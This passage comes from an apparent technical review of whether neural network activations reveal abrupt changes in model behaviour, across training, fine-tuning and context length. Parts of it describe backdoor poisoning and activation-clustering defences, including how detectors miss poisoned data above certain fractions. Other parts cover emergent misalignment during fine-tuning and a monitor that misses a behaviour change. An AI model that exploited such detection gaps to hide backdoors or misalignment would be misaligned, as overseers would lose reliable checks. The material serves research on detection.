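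Rotation invariance can also hide a change that matters. In the earlier example, suppose the vector turns by 90 degrees but the multipliers stay at 2 and 0. The score falls from 6 to −2, while every rotation-invariant summary stays the same. To distinguish this from harmless drift, a researcher has to look at what the later layers do with the activations.

### What activations imply about the output

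When the weights are fixed, the input can affect the output only through the activations. If we take the vectors of all the tokens at one layer, they determine everything that the later layers compute. No later step can make two groups of inputs easier to tell apart than they already are at that layer. In terms of total variation distance,

D(outputs) ≤ D(activations).

For example, suppose a model answers yes to 20 per cent of one group of prompts and 90 per cent of another. The distance between the outputs is 0.7, so an ideal classifier given equal numbers of both groups can identify the group from the activations at least 85 per cent of the time. This guarantee requires the vectors of all the tokens. A study that stores only the last token's vector can miss a difference that is in another token's vector until attention moves it to the last token in a later layer.

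This inequality doesn't guarantee a peak at the point where the output changes. For example, a prompt might ask whether a number is larger than 42. If the rest of the prompt is fixed, each number produces exactly one set of vectors, so a classifier can distinguish any two numbers perfectly, whether or not the answer changes between them. Varying the wording adds some noise, but the curve will still be flat if the activations encode the number clearly.

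A change in a network's activations doesn't always change its behaviour, because later layers may ignore part of what is in the activations. From about 2016, many researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to test whether activations contained information such as syntactic categories or sentence length. Barez and colleagues write that these studies produced a rich catalogue of such information, but that researchers still need to consider carefully what its presence shows. Since a network can carry information it doesn't use, researchers need a causal test to find out whether it uses the information, such as altering the activations and watching the output.

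Across checkpoints, a change in one layer's activations is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in the output. If training changes only the layers after layer 10, the output can change completely while the activations at layer 10 stay the same. If the coordinates at layer 10 drift and the later layers compensate, the activations change but the output doesn't.

| What varies | Must a change in output appear in one layer's activations? | Must a change in those activations reach the output? |
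|---|---|---|
| The input, such as a number in the prompt | Yes, in the vectors of all the tokens | No |
| The strength of a steering vector added at or before that layer | Yes, in the vectors of all the tokens | No |
| The training step | No, because later layers change too | No |
| Sampling temperature, for a fixed text | No, because it acts after the last layer | These activations don't change |

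### Finding poisoned training data

Even when the weights are fixed and the data are not saturated, unsupervised methods find the most prominent structure in the activations, which may not be the structure a researcher is looking for. In one case from security research, the most prominent structure was also the one being sought.

An attacker who can tamper with a network's training data can give the network a backdoor. In one well-known example, the attacker adds pictures of stop signs with a sticker on them and labels them as speed-limit signs. The trained network recognises ordinary signs correctly but mistakes any stop sign with the sticker for a speed-limit sign. Normal testing doesn't reveal the problem because the testers don't know to include signs with the sticker.

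In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reasoned that the network gives the doctored stop signs and the real speed limit signs the same label for different reasons, and that this difference should be visible in the activations even though it doesn't reach the output. Their method has five steps.

1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
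2. Record the activations of its last hidden layer for every training sample.
3. Group the samples by class and reduce each group's activations to ten dimensions.
4. Split each group in two with k-means.
5. Decide whether either half is poisoned.

The method uses the data's class labels but doesn't need labels showing which samples are poisoned. On handwritten digits with 10 per cent of the data poisoned, clustering the activations separated poisoned from clean samples with 99.97 per cent accuracy, compared with 58.6 per cent for clustering the raw images. On road signs and film reviews, clustering the activations reached 100 per cent accuracy.

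Chen and colleagues also tested whether the method would cluster samples by digit instead of by whether they were poisoned. They combined the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with images of 4, 5 and 6. The clusters still separated poisoned samples from clean ones with 99.9 per cent accuracy. Their explanation is that training required the network to distinguish all three digits from a 4, but not a 7 from an 8, which made the difference between clean and poisoned samples prominent.

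The fifth step is necessary because k-means also splits clean classes, usually fairly evenly but sometimes 70 to 30. The silhouette score, which measures how well separated the groups are, was 0.11 or lower for all the clean classes, but also for two of the ten poisoned ones (0.09 and 0.10). The most reliable test was to retrain the network without a suspect group and then classify that group. The retrained network mostly gave clean samples their original label and poisoned samples the label of the class they came from. This test checks the clusters against the network's behaviour instead of their shape.

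*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that poisoned and clean samples don't separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single altered pixel in an image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (2023) replaces k-means with a method that groups points by density, so that samples with different triggers can form separate clusters.

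In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) found that activation clustering caught 96 per cent of the poisoned images when they made up 5 per cent of all the CIFAR-10 training images, but none when they made up 10 per cent. At 10 per cent, the backdoor worked on 97 per cent of the test images that contained the trigger.

The likely cause is the rule for deciding which cluster is suspicious. To avoid false alarms on clean classes, Tamang's program flags the smaller cluster only if it contains at most 35 per cent of the class. Each CIFAR-10 class starts with a tenth of the images. If an attacker moves another 5 per cent of the data set into one class, a third of that class is poisoned, just below the limit. If the attacker moves 10 per cent, half of the class is poisoned and the program flags nothing, even though the two clusters may be as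 clear as before.

Tamang also tested spectral signatures, which score each sample by its squared distance from the class average along the first principal component. AUROC, the chance that a poisoned sample scores higher than a clean one, fell from 0.93 with 1 per cent of the images poisoned to 0.81 with 5 per cent and 0.55 with 10 per cent. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The even split would explain this too, because both groups are then equally far from the average.

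If a network changes in the middle of a sweep, about half the samples come from each side of the change. A detector designed to find a small group of odd samples is therefore poorly suited to finding a transition.

### Searching for truth in activations

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find out from unlabelled activations whether a model represents a statement as true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), pairs each yes-or-no question with both answers, exactly one of which must be true, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".

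The two texts also differ in their last word, which has a large effect on the activations. To reduce this effect, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average vector of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" vector, and did the same for "No". They then trained a probe that turns a weighted sum of the activations into a number between 0 and 1. If p⁺ is its output for "Yes" and p⁻ its output for "No", training minimises the average of

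[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe that always output 0.5 would also make this term zero, so the second term rewards confidence. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 have a loss of 0.01, and outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten data sets and six models, one of which had been trained on most of the data sets. Across the other five models, CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2 per cent. Prompting the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2 per cent, and a probe trained on the correct answers gave 83.7 per cent. The loss doesn't determine which side of the CCS probe means "true", so they used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy. That choice uses one piece of information from the labels, though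 they also outline a way to make it without labels.

The first principal component of the differences between the "Yes" and "No" vectors did almost as well, at 70.1 per cent. So in these data sets, the pairs often differed most in whether "Yes" was the correct answer.

In one experiment, a change in behaviour appeared in some activations but not in others. When Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before each prompt, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. The accuracy of CCS did not fall when it used activations from the encoder, the part of the model that reads the prompt. With activations from the decoder, the part that writes the answer, CCS's accuracy fell from 81.0 to 73.5 per cent. A researcher who monitored only the direction that CCS found in the encoder would have missed the change in behaviour. The wrong answers may not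 have caused the change, however, because correctly answered questions had a similar effect.

### Prominent features that are not truth

Burns and colleagues justified CCS by arguing that few features of a language model other than truth would satisfy its consistency condition. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that every yes-or-no property of a question can satisfy that condition.

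A probe could track whether a question contains the word "cat", outputting 1 for the "Yes" text and 0 for the "No" text if it does, and the reverse if it doesn't. The two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. The proof shows that such a probe exists, but not that a weighted sum of the activations can express it or that training will find it. The probe that training finds depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure.

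Farquhar and colleagues then tested the methods in practice. In one experiment, they added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the rest, and gave the reviews to a model with 70 billion weights. CCS, PCA and k-means had previously sorted the reviews well into positive and negative, but now their accuracy fell to 50 per cent, the same as guessing. PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by the added word instead, as did CCS from many, but not all, of its random starting weights.

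In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, again assigned at random. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and did poorly on the review. Farquhar and colleagues add that the probes may have been detecting whether the word for her opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt, rather than her opinion.

Results were less uniform when the distraction was subtler. In another experiment, Alice's examples showed that she always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies, but the prompt didn't contain her answer to the current question. Nearly half the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would give on company texts, while PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic. Even so, a plot of the first three principal components showed four clusters, one for each combination of topic and company or non-company text, so a different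 clustering rule could have picked out either distinction.

A sweep over a control parameter offers some protection against these distractions. If half the texts end with "Banana" at every checkpoint, the word divides the samples but produces no boundary along the sweep. Prominent features that change with the control parameter can still mislead a method. For example, a sweep over context length also changes every token's position in the text, and a method may detect that shift in position instead of a change in behaviour.

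In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS, PCA and several other methods on Llama 3.1 models. They gave the models a correct and an incorrect solution to school maths problems and altered one of the two, chosen at random. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed accuracy by less than 5 points in most cases, and a different verb tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement is the most prominent of these features to the model.

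They also used public statements that had separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt was a question about accuracy, the answers from nearly all the methods matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels. The exception was a method that combined many principal components instead of using only the first, but this didn't reliably help on other tasks.

The opposite problem arises when the feature a researcher wants is not prominent. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for a consistent set of labels that a model can easily predict from one another. In one test, the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no information about this preference, and the method did no better than chance. A behaviour that nobody has thought to look for could be just as inconspicuous, so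 finding no clusters is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

Rare behaviour is difficult for a similar reason. Canavan and colleagues trained probes on sequences of computer commands, then tested whether the probes ranked safe sequences above malicious ones. When at least 99 per cent of the training sequences were safe, no unsupervised method had an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained on labelled examples of a much easier task, comparing numbers, reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-weight model but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-weight one. Imbalance was not always harmful, though. On the maths problems, CCS and PCA did at least as well when every training solution was wrong as when half were right, which Canavan and colleagues had not expected.

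## Can activations show when a model changed during training?

Two abrupt changes during training can serve as test cases for a detector because researchers know roughly when each one happens and which mechanism forms. One is the formation of induction heads in language models, and the other is grokking in small networks trained on modular addition.

### Induction heads and grokking

Induction heads help a model continue a repeated sequence, such as the text A B C A B. An attention head in an early layer adds information about the preceding token to each token's vector, so the vector for C records that C follows B. At the second B, the induction head, in a later layer, attends mostly to positions that follow a B. It copies information from C, which makes C the most likely next token.

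Olsson and colleagues (2022), as summarised by Barez and colleagues, followed this mechanism across checkpoints. Early in training, the models relied on how common each token is and gained nothing from the earlier A B. After roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, induction heads appeared and, with them, the gain from extra context rose sharply.

The sharp rise can occur without any single head changing abruptly. In controlled experiments that Barez and colleagues describe, many heads gradually took on induction-like behaviour, and their combined effect produced the jump. A detector applied to one head's activations might find only gradual change, even though the model's behaviour jumped.

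In a standard experiment on grokking, the delayed jump from memorising examples to solving new ones, a one-layer transformer learns to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm in the finished network, which treats each number k as an angle wk, where w is a whole multiple of 2π/113. The identity

cos w(x + y) = cos wx cos wy − sin wx sin wy

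gives the angle of the sum from quantities that depend on x and y separately. Each possible answer z then gets a score that depends on cos w(x + y − z), which is largest for the correct remainder. For example, 100 + 20 = 120 leaves a remainder of 7. Since 120 and 7 differ by 113, their angles differ by a whole number of turns, so the answer 7 gets the highest score.

Once researchers know which values of w the finished network uses, they can go back to an earlier checkpoint, remove everything that doesn't involve those values, and measure the loss. This loss is a progress measure, a number that tracks a mechanism as it forms. Nanda and colleagues used such measures to show that the mechanism grew gradually while test accuracy was still near chance. Test accuracy jumped only when the mechanism was nearly complete, and the network then lost its memorising components.

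Nobody could have computed this measure before understanding the algorithm, because it requires knowing the values of w and that angles matter. Barez and colleagues warn that nearly all evidence of internal changes preceding behavioural ones is retrospective in this way. They do report similar sequences in language models. Attention patterns that follow sentence structure appeared before scores on a grammar test improved, and circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau before factual knowledge improved rapidly. An activation-based detector could in principle pick up such changes early, but the researchers who found them knew which mechanism to look for.

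### A phase diagram for training

A detector that doesn't require this knowledge could compare activations from successive checkpoints, as physicists compare spin configurations at successive temperatures. Two short searches of the preprint literature found no study that applies learning by confusion to a language model's hidden activations, though they could have missed one. The closest work is the phase diagram by Song and colleagues.

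Song and colleagues combine its two coordinates, u (how far a document stands out from the others) and d (the participation ratio of its token vectors), into

E = u / (√d + u),

which is approximately the average cosine similarity between two token vectors from the same document, measured relative to the average of the other documents. At the centre of the working phase, the region where trained models settle, E is about 0.09. In five trained models, a classifier given a single token's vector identified its document more accurately at layers with a higher E. The coordinates therefore capture information that later layers could use, but this is information about which document a token comes from, not about any particular skill.

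The measurements used 96 long documents, divided equally among books, scientific papers and government reports. Song and colleagues built the 156 untrained runs from the eight trained models by replacing the weights inside the layers with random numbers. The input embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors before the first layer, kept their trained values. In the deeper layers, 58 of these runs ended mainly in the collapse region, 90 in the noise region and 8 in the working phase.

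Since a document's path through the layers of an untrained network can pass through the working phase without staying there, its position at one layer isn't enough to identify the phase. Song and colleagues therefore also model how the path moves. If x is the position (log u, log d) at layer t, and v is the step that led there from the previous layer, then

v(t+1) = α v(t) + F(x) + noise.

The inertia α is the share of one step that carries over to the next, and F is the average push at a given position. Inertia was 0.29 in the untrained networks and close to zero in the trained ones. Near the centre of the working phase, F pushed paths back towards the centre in trained networks but away from it along one direction in untrained ones. In this region, the gap between two paths shrank by about 1 per cent per layer in trained networks and grew by about 2 per cent in untrained ones.

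Song and colleagues then applied these measurements to 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, from step 0 to step 143,000. Between steps 256 and 512, the share of deep-layer points in the working phase jumped from almost zero to a large majority, and inertia dropped to near zero. The rate at which paths converge also rose from about zero to a positive value, but without a jump. They interpret this as a phase transition.

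### How strong is the evidence for a transition?

Song and colleagues made most of the decisions that the physicists' methods are meant to avoid. They chose the two coordinates by hand and drew the boundary from labelled examples. For each position in the diagram, they took the 2,000 nearest points from the trained and untrained networks, and counted the position as part of the working phase if the trained points had more than half the total weight. This is the method of labelling the extremes, with random networks at one end and finished models at the other. If the boundary applies to Pythia at all, a finished Pythia model should fall on the trained side, so the only new information is when during training it crosses the boundary.

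It is uncertain how well the boundary applies to Pythia. The trained and untrained networks processed 16,384 tokens of each document, but Pythia can process only 2,048. The final Pythia checkpoint has a u of 0.63 and a d of 27, far from the centre at 1.08 and 117. On the diagram's logarithmic scale, this distance is about eight times the typical spread among the eight trained models. Song and colleagues caution against comparing Pythia's inertia and convergence rate directly with those of the two groups, partly because of the different text length, and the same caution should apply to the boundary.

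Step 0 is a clearer problem, because 89 per cent of Pythia's deep-layer points were already in the working phase before any training. They had left it by step 64, the earliest trained checkpoint in the sample, and were back by step 512. Song and colleagues assign step 0 to the drifting phase anyway, because its inertia is high and its path keeps moving in almost the same direction from layer to layer. This is a reasonable use of their model of motion, but it means the share of points in the working phase can't serve as an order parameter by itself.

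They also show that the drop in inertia follows from the share of points in each phase. They assume one inertia value for the working phase and another for the drifting phase, then average the two, weighted by share. The best-fit values, −0.04 and 0.54, reproduce the drop. But almost all the checkpoints they fitted have a share close to zero or one. A formula with one adjustable value for each group would match nearly any quantity that differs between early and late checkpoints, so the good fit adds little evidence of a phase transition.

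The drop in inertia is the best evidence. Song and colleagues calculated inertia separately for each checkpoint without using the boundary, and by this measure step 0 belongs with the other early checkpoints. The drop was also much larger than the differences between later checkpoints. However, it depends on the two chosen coordinates, and Pythia has no public checkpoint between steps 256 and 512 to show how gradual the change was. The measurements at these checkpoints are also all internal, so they don't show whether the model's output changed at the same time.

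### Comparing the dates

Other studies of Pythia report changes in both activations and output, but some date them by training step and others by the number of tokens seen. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), a study of 50 training runs, reports that each step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. The jump Song and colleagues found therefore lies between 0.54 and 1.07 billion tokens.

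In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) compared checkpoints of Pythia-1B more directly. They gave each checkpoint the same sentences, recorded the activations in a middle layer, and calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of checkpoints. Activations changed markedly between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, or roughly steps 64 to 2,000. Over the same period, the model's accuracy at choosing the correct verb form rose from about 50 per cent (chance) to over 90 per cent.

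| Change in Pythia | Model size | Steps | Tokens (billions) | Data used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics of generated text change (Nakaishi and colleagues) | 160M | About 100 and 1,000 | 0.2 and 2.1 | Outputs |
| Inertia drops (Song and colleagues) | 1.4B | 256–512 | 0.54–1.07 | Activations |
| Similarity and verb accuracy change (Bayazit and colleagues) | 1B | 64–2,000 | 0.13–4 | Activations and outputs |
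| Answers to test questions stop being random (van der Wal and colleagues) | 14M–410M | About 1,000 | 2.1 | Outputs |
| Induction heads and other circuits form (work cited by van der Wal and colleagues) | Several | 1,000–5,000 | 2–10 | Internal mechanisms |

The jump that Song and colleagues reported falls inside the window that Bayazit and colleagues identified, but this is weak confirmation because the window ends about 30 times later than it starts. A smaller change in verb accuracy at about 1 billion tokens matches the jump more closely, and suggests that the model learned some kinds of agreement before others. Song and colleagues mention the formation of induction heads as a similar abrupt change, but the jump seems too early to be that, because in Pythia those heads form after about 2 billion tokens or more.

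Coordinate drift alone can lower the similarity scores, because cosine similarity compares activations in their original coordinates. In the two other models that Bayazit and colleagues studied, activations continued to change long after accuracy had levelled off. For OLMo-1B, accuracy mostly stopped improving after 33 billion tokens, but the activations were still changing at 3 trillion. The similarity scores alone could not have shown which changes affected verb agreement, and Bayazit and colleagues also used accuracy to choose which checkpoints to study.

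The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, can also affect such comparisons. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes to extract linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from activations at successive checkpoints, and measured the angle between the directions that probes at neighbouring checkpoints used. The angle peaked at around step 2,000 and later declined to about 20 degrees, roughly following the learning rate. A detector that measures how fast activations change could therefore just track the learning rate schedule.

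To find out what changed, Bayazit and colleagues trained a crosscoder, a network that describes the activations of several checkpoints with one shared list of 16,384 features. Each feature can point in a different direction at each checkpoint, which helps with coordinate drift. They then estimated how much removing each feature would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb form. If this effect has size e₁, e₂ and e₃ at three checkpoints, the first checkpoint's share is

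e₁ / (e₁ + e₂ + e₃).

One feature in Pythia-1B responds to the singular noun "woman". Its shares were 0.55 at 1 billion tokens, 0.10 at 4 billion and 0.34 at 286 billion. A feature for plural nouns that refer to people, such as "students", had shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30, so it became important for verb agreement only after 1 billion tokens. These results show what changed, which a peak in a detector does not. But they cover only the chosen checkpoints, and the ranking depends on a task with known correct answers.

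### Hidden Markov models of the weights

Methods that rely less on a hand-picked skill mostly use data other than activations. *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the weights. It calculates 14 statistics for each checkpoint, such as the average size and variance of the weights, and fits a hidden Markov model to them. This model assumes that each checkpoint is in one of a few unobserved states, each with its own typical values for the statistics and its own probabilities of moving to other states. The fitting procedure infers the states from the sequence of statistics, without labels.

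They tested this on 40 runs of the modular addition task. All the runs started in the same state and eventually reached the same low-loss state, but by different routes. The runs that generalised fastest moved directly from the first state to the last, as the overall size of their weights (the L2 norm) fell by 1.68 standard deviations. Slower runs passed through other states, after the norm fell by either 0.59 or 2.08 standard deviations. The time a run spent in each state explained 98 per cent of the variation in how long it took to generalise.

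The size of the weights is a plausible clue to grokking. Training in these experiments penalises large weights, and Barez and colleagues report one explanation, that the general solution uses weights more efficiently than memorisation does. But the boundaries between states don't match the known transitions. The network memorised its training examples while still in its starting state, so the model placed no boundary at an abrupt fall in training loss.

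A hidden Markov model can also divide gradual change into states. Hu and colleagues found that an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, learned smoothly. The hidden Markov model still produced a chain of several states, with the size of the classifier's weights increasing from each state to the next. As with k-means, dividing the data into groups isn't evidence of a boundary between them.

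The same problem may affect results from language models. Van der Wal and colleagues fitted five states to the weight statistics of their Pythia runs. In the smallest model, the state changed at about steps 5,000, 38,000, 72,000 and 108,000, so each of the last four states lasted between 33,000 and 36,000 steps. A steady drift divided into states would look much the same. The intervals were less even in larger models. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) also uses a hidden Markov model with 14 weight statistics and five states, and treats the number of states only as a way to set a coarse resolution.

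The method was more useful for detecting unusual runs. Two of the ten runs of the 410-million-weight model had sudden jumps in loss, and both left the usual sequence of states long before their test scores fell. However, van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final performance reliably, which leaves little time for a warning.

### Splitting up the loss

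A change that affects only some examples may not show in the average loss but be clear in the losses on those examples. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) uses this idea in a method called POLCA. POLCA also splits each example's loss according to how the weights moved, because one example may depend on several skills learned at different times.

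1. At intervals during training, find the directions in weight space along which the slope of the loss changes fastest.
2. For each example and direction, estimate how much movement along that direction changed the example's loss.
3. Add up these changes over training to get a curve for each example and direction.
4. Within each direction, cluster examples whose curves have similar shapes.

The second step's estimate is mainly the slope of the example's loss along the direction, multiplied by the distance the weights moved along it. If the slope is −3 and the weights move by 0.01, this direction contributes −0.03 to the change in loss. If another direction contributed +0.03 at the same time, the example's total loss would stay the same, and the two changes would be visible only after splitting the loss by direction.

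Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a three-layer transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require carrying a 1 from the previous column. When they clustered the ordinary loss curves, the clusters largely matched the position of the digit, and carries made up at most 51 per cent of any cluster. With POLCA, the highest share was 97 per cent.

Part of this improvement may come from having more clusters to choose from, because POLCA produces a separate set for each of up to 50 directions. An older method that splits the loss by individual weights also has this advantage but reached only 79 per cent. On a small model trained on Wikipedia, POLCA found clusters with a shared grammatical pattern, such as places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence.

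Meeting POLCA's definition of a breakthrough is weak evidence that a change was abrupt. POLCA places a cluster's breakthrough at the point where the curve's rate of change increases most, and counts it as hidden if this happens on average after the overall loss has flattened. Even a smooth curve has such a point. Kangaslahti and colleagues show plots with visibly sudden changes, but the 36 per cent of addition clusters that met the definition may include some that changed gradually. POLCA also requires frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation, and Kangaslahti and colleagues have tested it only on small models.

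### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient is a number calculated from how the loss changes when the weights move a little. It comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which different weights can produce the same behaviour. Near a minimum of the loss, the volume of weights with loss within ε of that minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε shrinks, where λ is the coefficient.

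For example, if a model has two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the region with loss below ε is a disc with area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is w₁² and the second weight has no effect, the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100 but the strip's area by a factor of only 10. A lower λ means more changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged, so the model is effectively simpler.

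For large networks, researchers estimate λ by letting the weights wander randomly near a checkpoint and recording the loss. Barez and colleagues report that the estimates for transformers change at the same time as known events, including stages in the specialisation of attention heads. The researcher doesn't have to choose a skill or understand its mechanism. But λ is a single number for the whole network, so it doesn't show what changed. Researchers have matched its changes to particular events only by examining the model after training, and nobody has yet shown that λ can predict a transition. The definition of λ also assumes a minimum of the loss, which a checkpoint from the middle of training may not have reached.

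### Abrupt changes during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller data set. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, also starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), Turner and colleagues reported a phase transition of this kind in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Across model families and sizes, the directions responsible for misalignment formed within a narrow window of training steps.

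Turner and colleagues used a form of fine-tuning that makes such a direction easy to find. It leaves the original weight matrix W unchanged and adds a correction made from only two vectors, a and b. For an input x, the layer's output becomes

Wx + (a·x) b.

The correction always moves the output along b, and only the amount depends on the input. A researcher can therefore track the direction of b across training steps from the weights, without collecting activations. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many directions at once, so this method doesn't directly apply to it.

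The same 2026 paper reports that Arnold and Lörch (2025) found that the gradient norm, which measures how steeply the loss changes with the weights, peaked well before the model's behaviour changed. Researchers can use this peak as a warning sign without naming a trait, but it doesn't distinguish misalignment from anything else a model might learn quickly.

Activations can show what changed. Barez and colleagues describe persona vectors, which are directions in activation space that correspond to character traits such as malice or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Software can derive a vector from a written description of the trait. A researcher can then project the model's activations at each checkpoint onto the vector to get a single number for that trait. Personality changes during fine-tuning correlate strongly with movement along the corresponding vector. Barez and colleagues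 also cite work in which persona features in the activations predicted whether a fine-tuned model would show emergent misalignment.

A persona vector is closer to a progress measure than to an unlabelled detector, because someone has to name the trait in advance. The correlation also doesn't show when the change happened. Activations might move gradually along the vector while the model's answers change abruptly, as in grokking, or both might change at once.

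Running PCA on the differences between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning might reveal the direction without anyone having to name the trait. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* cites a finding by Soligo and colleagues (2025) that misaligned models from different training conditions develop similar linear representations of misalignment, and PCA might recover this shared direction. But the largest differences could also come from something harmless, such as a change in writing style.

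## Can activations show a switch in a model whose training is finished?

A finished model's internal coordinates don't drift as they do between checkpoints, so activations from different inputs are directly comparable. Any switch in its output must also come with a change somewhere in the activations, which isn't guaranteed across checkpoints. Researchers must vary something other than the training step, such as prompt length or the strength of a steering vector. Some studies instead compare layers, positions within an answer, or models of different sizes.

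### Context length

A long enough prompt can give a familiar word a new role. In *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's activations change to reflect that role. They placed unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a square grid, took a random walk across it, and used the sequence of words they reached as the prompt. A model that has inferred the layout can predict that the next word will be a neighbour of the last one.

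Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B. At each context length, they averaged each word's activations over the latest 50 tokens and ran PCA on the averages. As the context grew, the words arranged themselves into the grid on a plot of the first two components. Park and colleagues measured the fit with the Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ |hᵢ − hⱼ|²,

where hᵢ is the average vector for word i and the sum runs over pairs of words that are neighbours on the grid. The energy is low when neighbours have similar vectors. Suppose four words form a ring, and their vectors lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. If the corners are in ring order, all four links have length 1 and the energy is 4. If two neighbouring words swap corners, two of the links become diagonals and the energy rises to 6.

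The energy would also be zero if all the words had the same vector. To rule this out, Park and colleagues repeated the calculation with the vectors rescaled to a fixed spread, and got similar but noisier curves.

In this task, the model's activations changed before its behaviour did. On square grids, rings and hexagonal grids, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy, the total probability the model gave to valid neighbours, began to climb quickly. The same happened in four other Llama and Gemma models.

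It is less clear how abrupt either change was. Park and colleagues call the reorganisation sudden in their abstract but describe a continuous development in the caption to their energy curves. The accuracy curve has a more definite bend, rising slowly and then more steeply when plotted against the logarithm of context length. They locate the bend by fitting two straight lines, but this method would give a meeting point for any curve that bends upwards, however gently.

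Park and colleagues also checked whether the model might just be copying neighbours from earlier in the prompt. A perfect copier would succeed whenever the current word had already appeared. For a grid of 25 words, they estimate the chance of this after N words as 1 − (24/25)^N, which is 87 per cent after 50 words. This curve has no slow start, and it didn't fit Llama's accuracy on the square grid or the ring. On hexagonal grids, Llama generally did worse than the copier, and they suggest it may use a different process there.

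The bend occurred at longer contexts on larger grids, following a power law. Park and colleagues compare this to percolation, where adding random links to a set of points produces a large connected cluster at a sharp threshold. They call the analogy loose because testing it would require graphs that differ in size by a factor of at least 100. The power law also describes only the bend's position. We would need to know whether the bend gets sharper as the grid grows to tell a transition from a crossover.

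Calculating the energy requires the grid, so it can't be used to detect a switch without labels. PCA doesn't require the grid, and Park and colleagues proved that it recovers the layout if the activations minimise the energy without collapsing to a point. In practice, the first two principal components matched the theoretical layout closely for the square grid (cosine similarity 0.95) and less well for the hexagonal one (about 0.75).

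PCA's first two components did not show a clear change in the model's behaviour when the words already had a familiar order. Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week in a shuffled ring. With enough context, the model's predictions switched from the usual order to the new one, but the first two components still showed the usual order. The new ring appeared in the third and fourth components.

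### Reorganisation without a change in behaviour

Park and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the components that encode the grid. They changed the last word's activations so that the first two components matched those of a different word. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent without the change. They describe the causal link as strong but incomplete.

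Whether the link between activations and behaviour holds can depend on the format of the prompt. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, found a similar reorganisation in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B. The models reliably continued the random walk with a valid neighbour when the walk formed the beginning of their own reply, but struggled when it was in the user's message, separated from the answer by a few formatting tokens. The activations matched the grid about equally well in both cases, if anything slightly better in the second.

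A harder task followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two steps below it on the grid. The models had to apply the rule to a new word. They reached about 40 per cent accuracy on a 4 by 4 grid, and mostly did worse on larger ones. When Lepori and colleagues stated each word's coordinates in the prompt, some models exceeded 75 per cent, so difficulty with the rule can't fully explain the low accuracy. A word's activations also followed the grid less closely in the examples than in the walk.

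Lepori and colleagues conclude that the reorganised activations are largely inert, meaning that the model can't use them in a new task. Activations can therefore change without a corresponding change in behaviour. A detector applied to activations during the walk would give nearly the same result for both prompt formats, although the model can use the grid in only one of them.

### How a gradual internal change produces a sharp switch

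A model's answers can also switch without any abrupt change in its activations. Suppose a model must answer yes or no, and x is the score for yes minus the score for no. The probability of yes is then

p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

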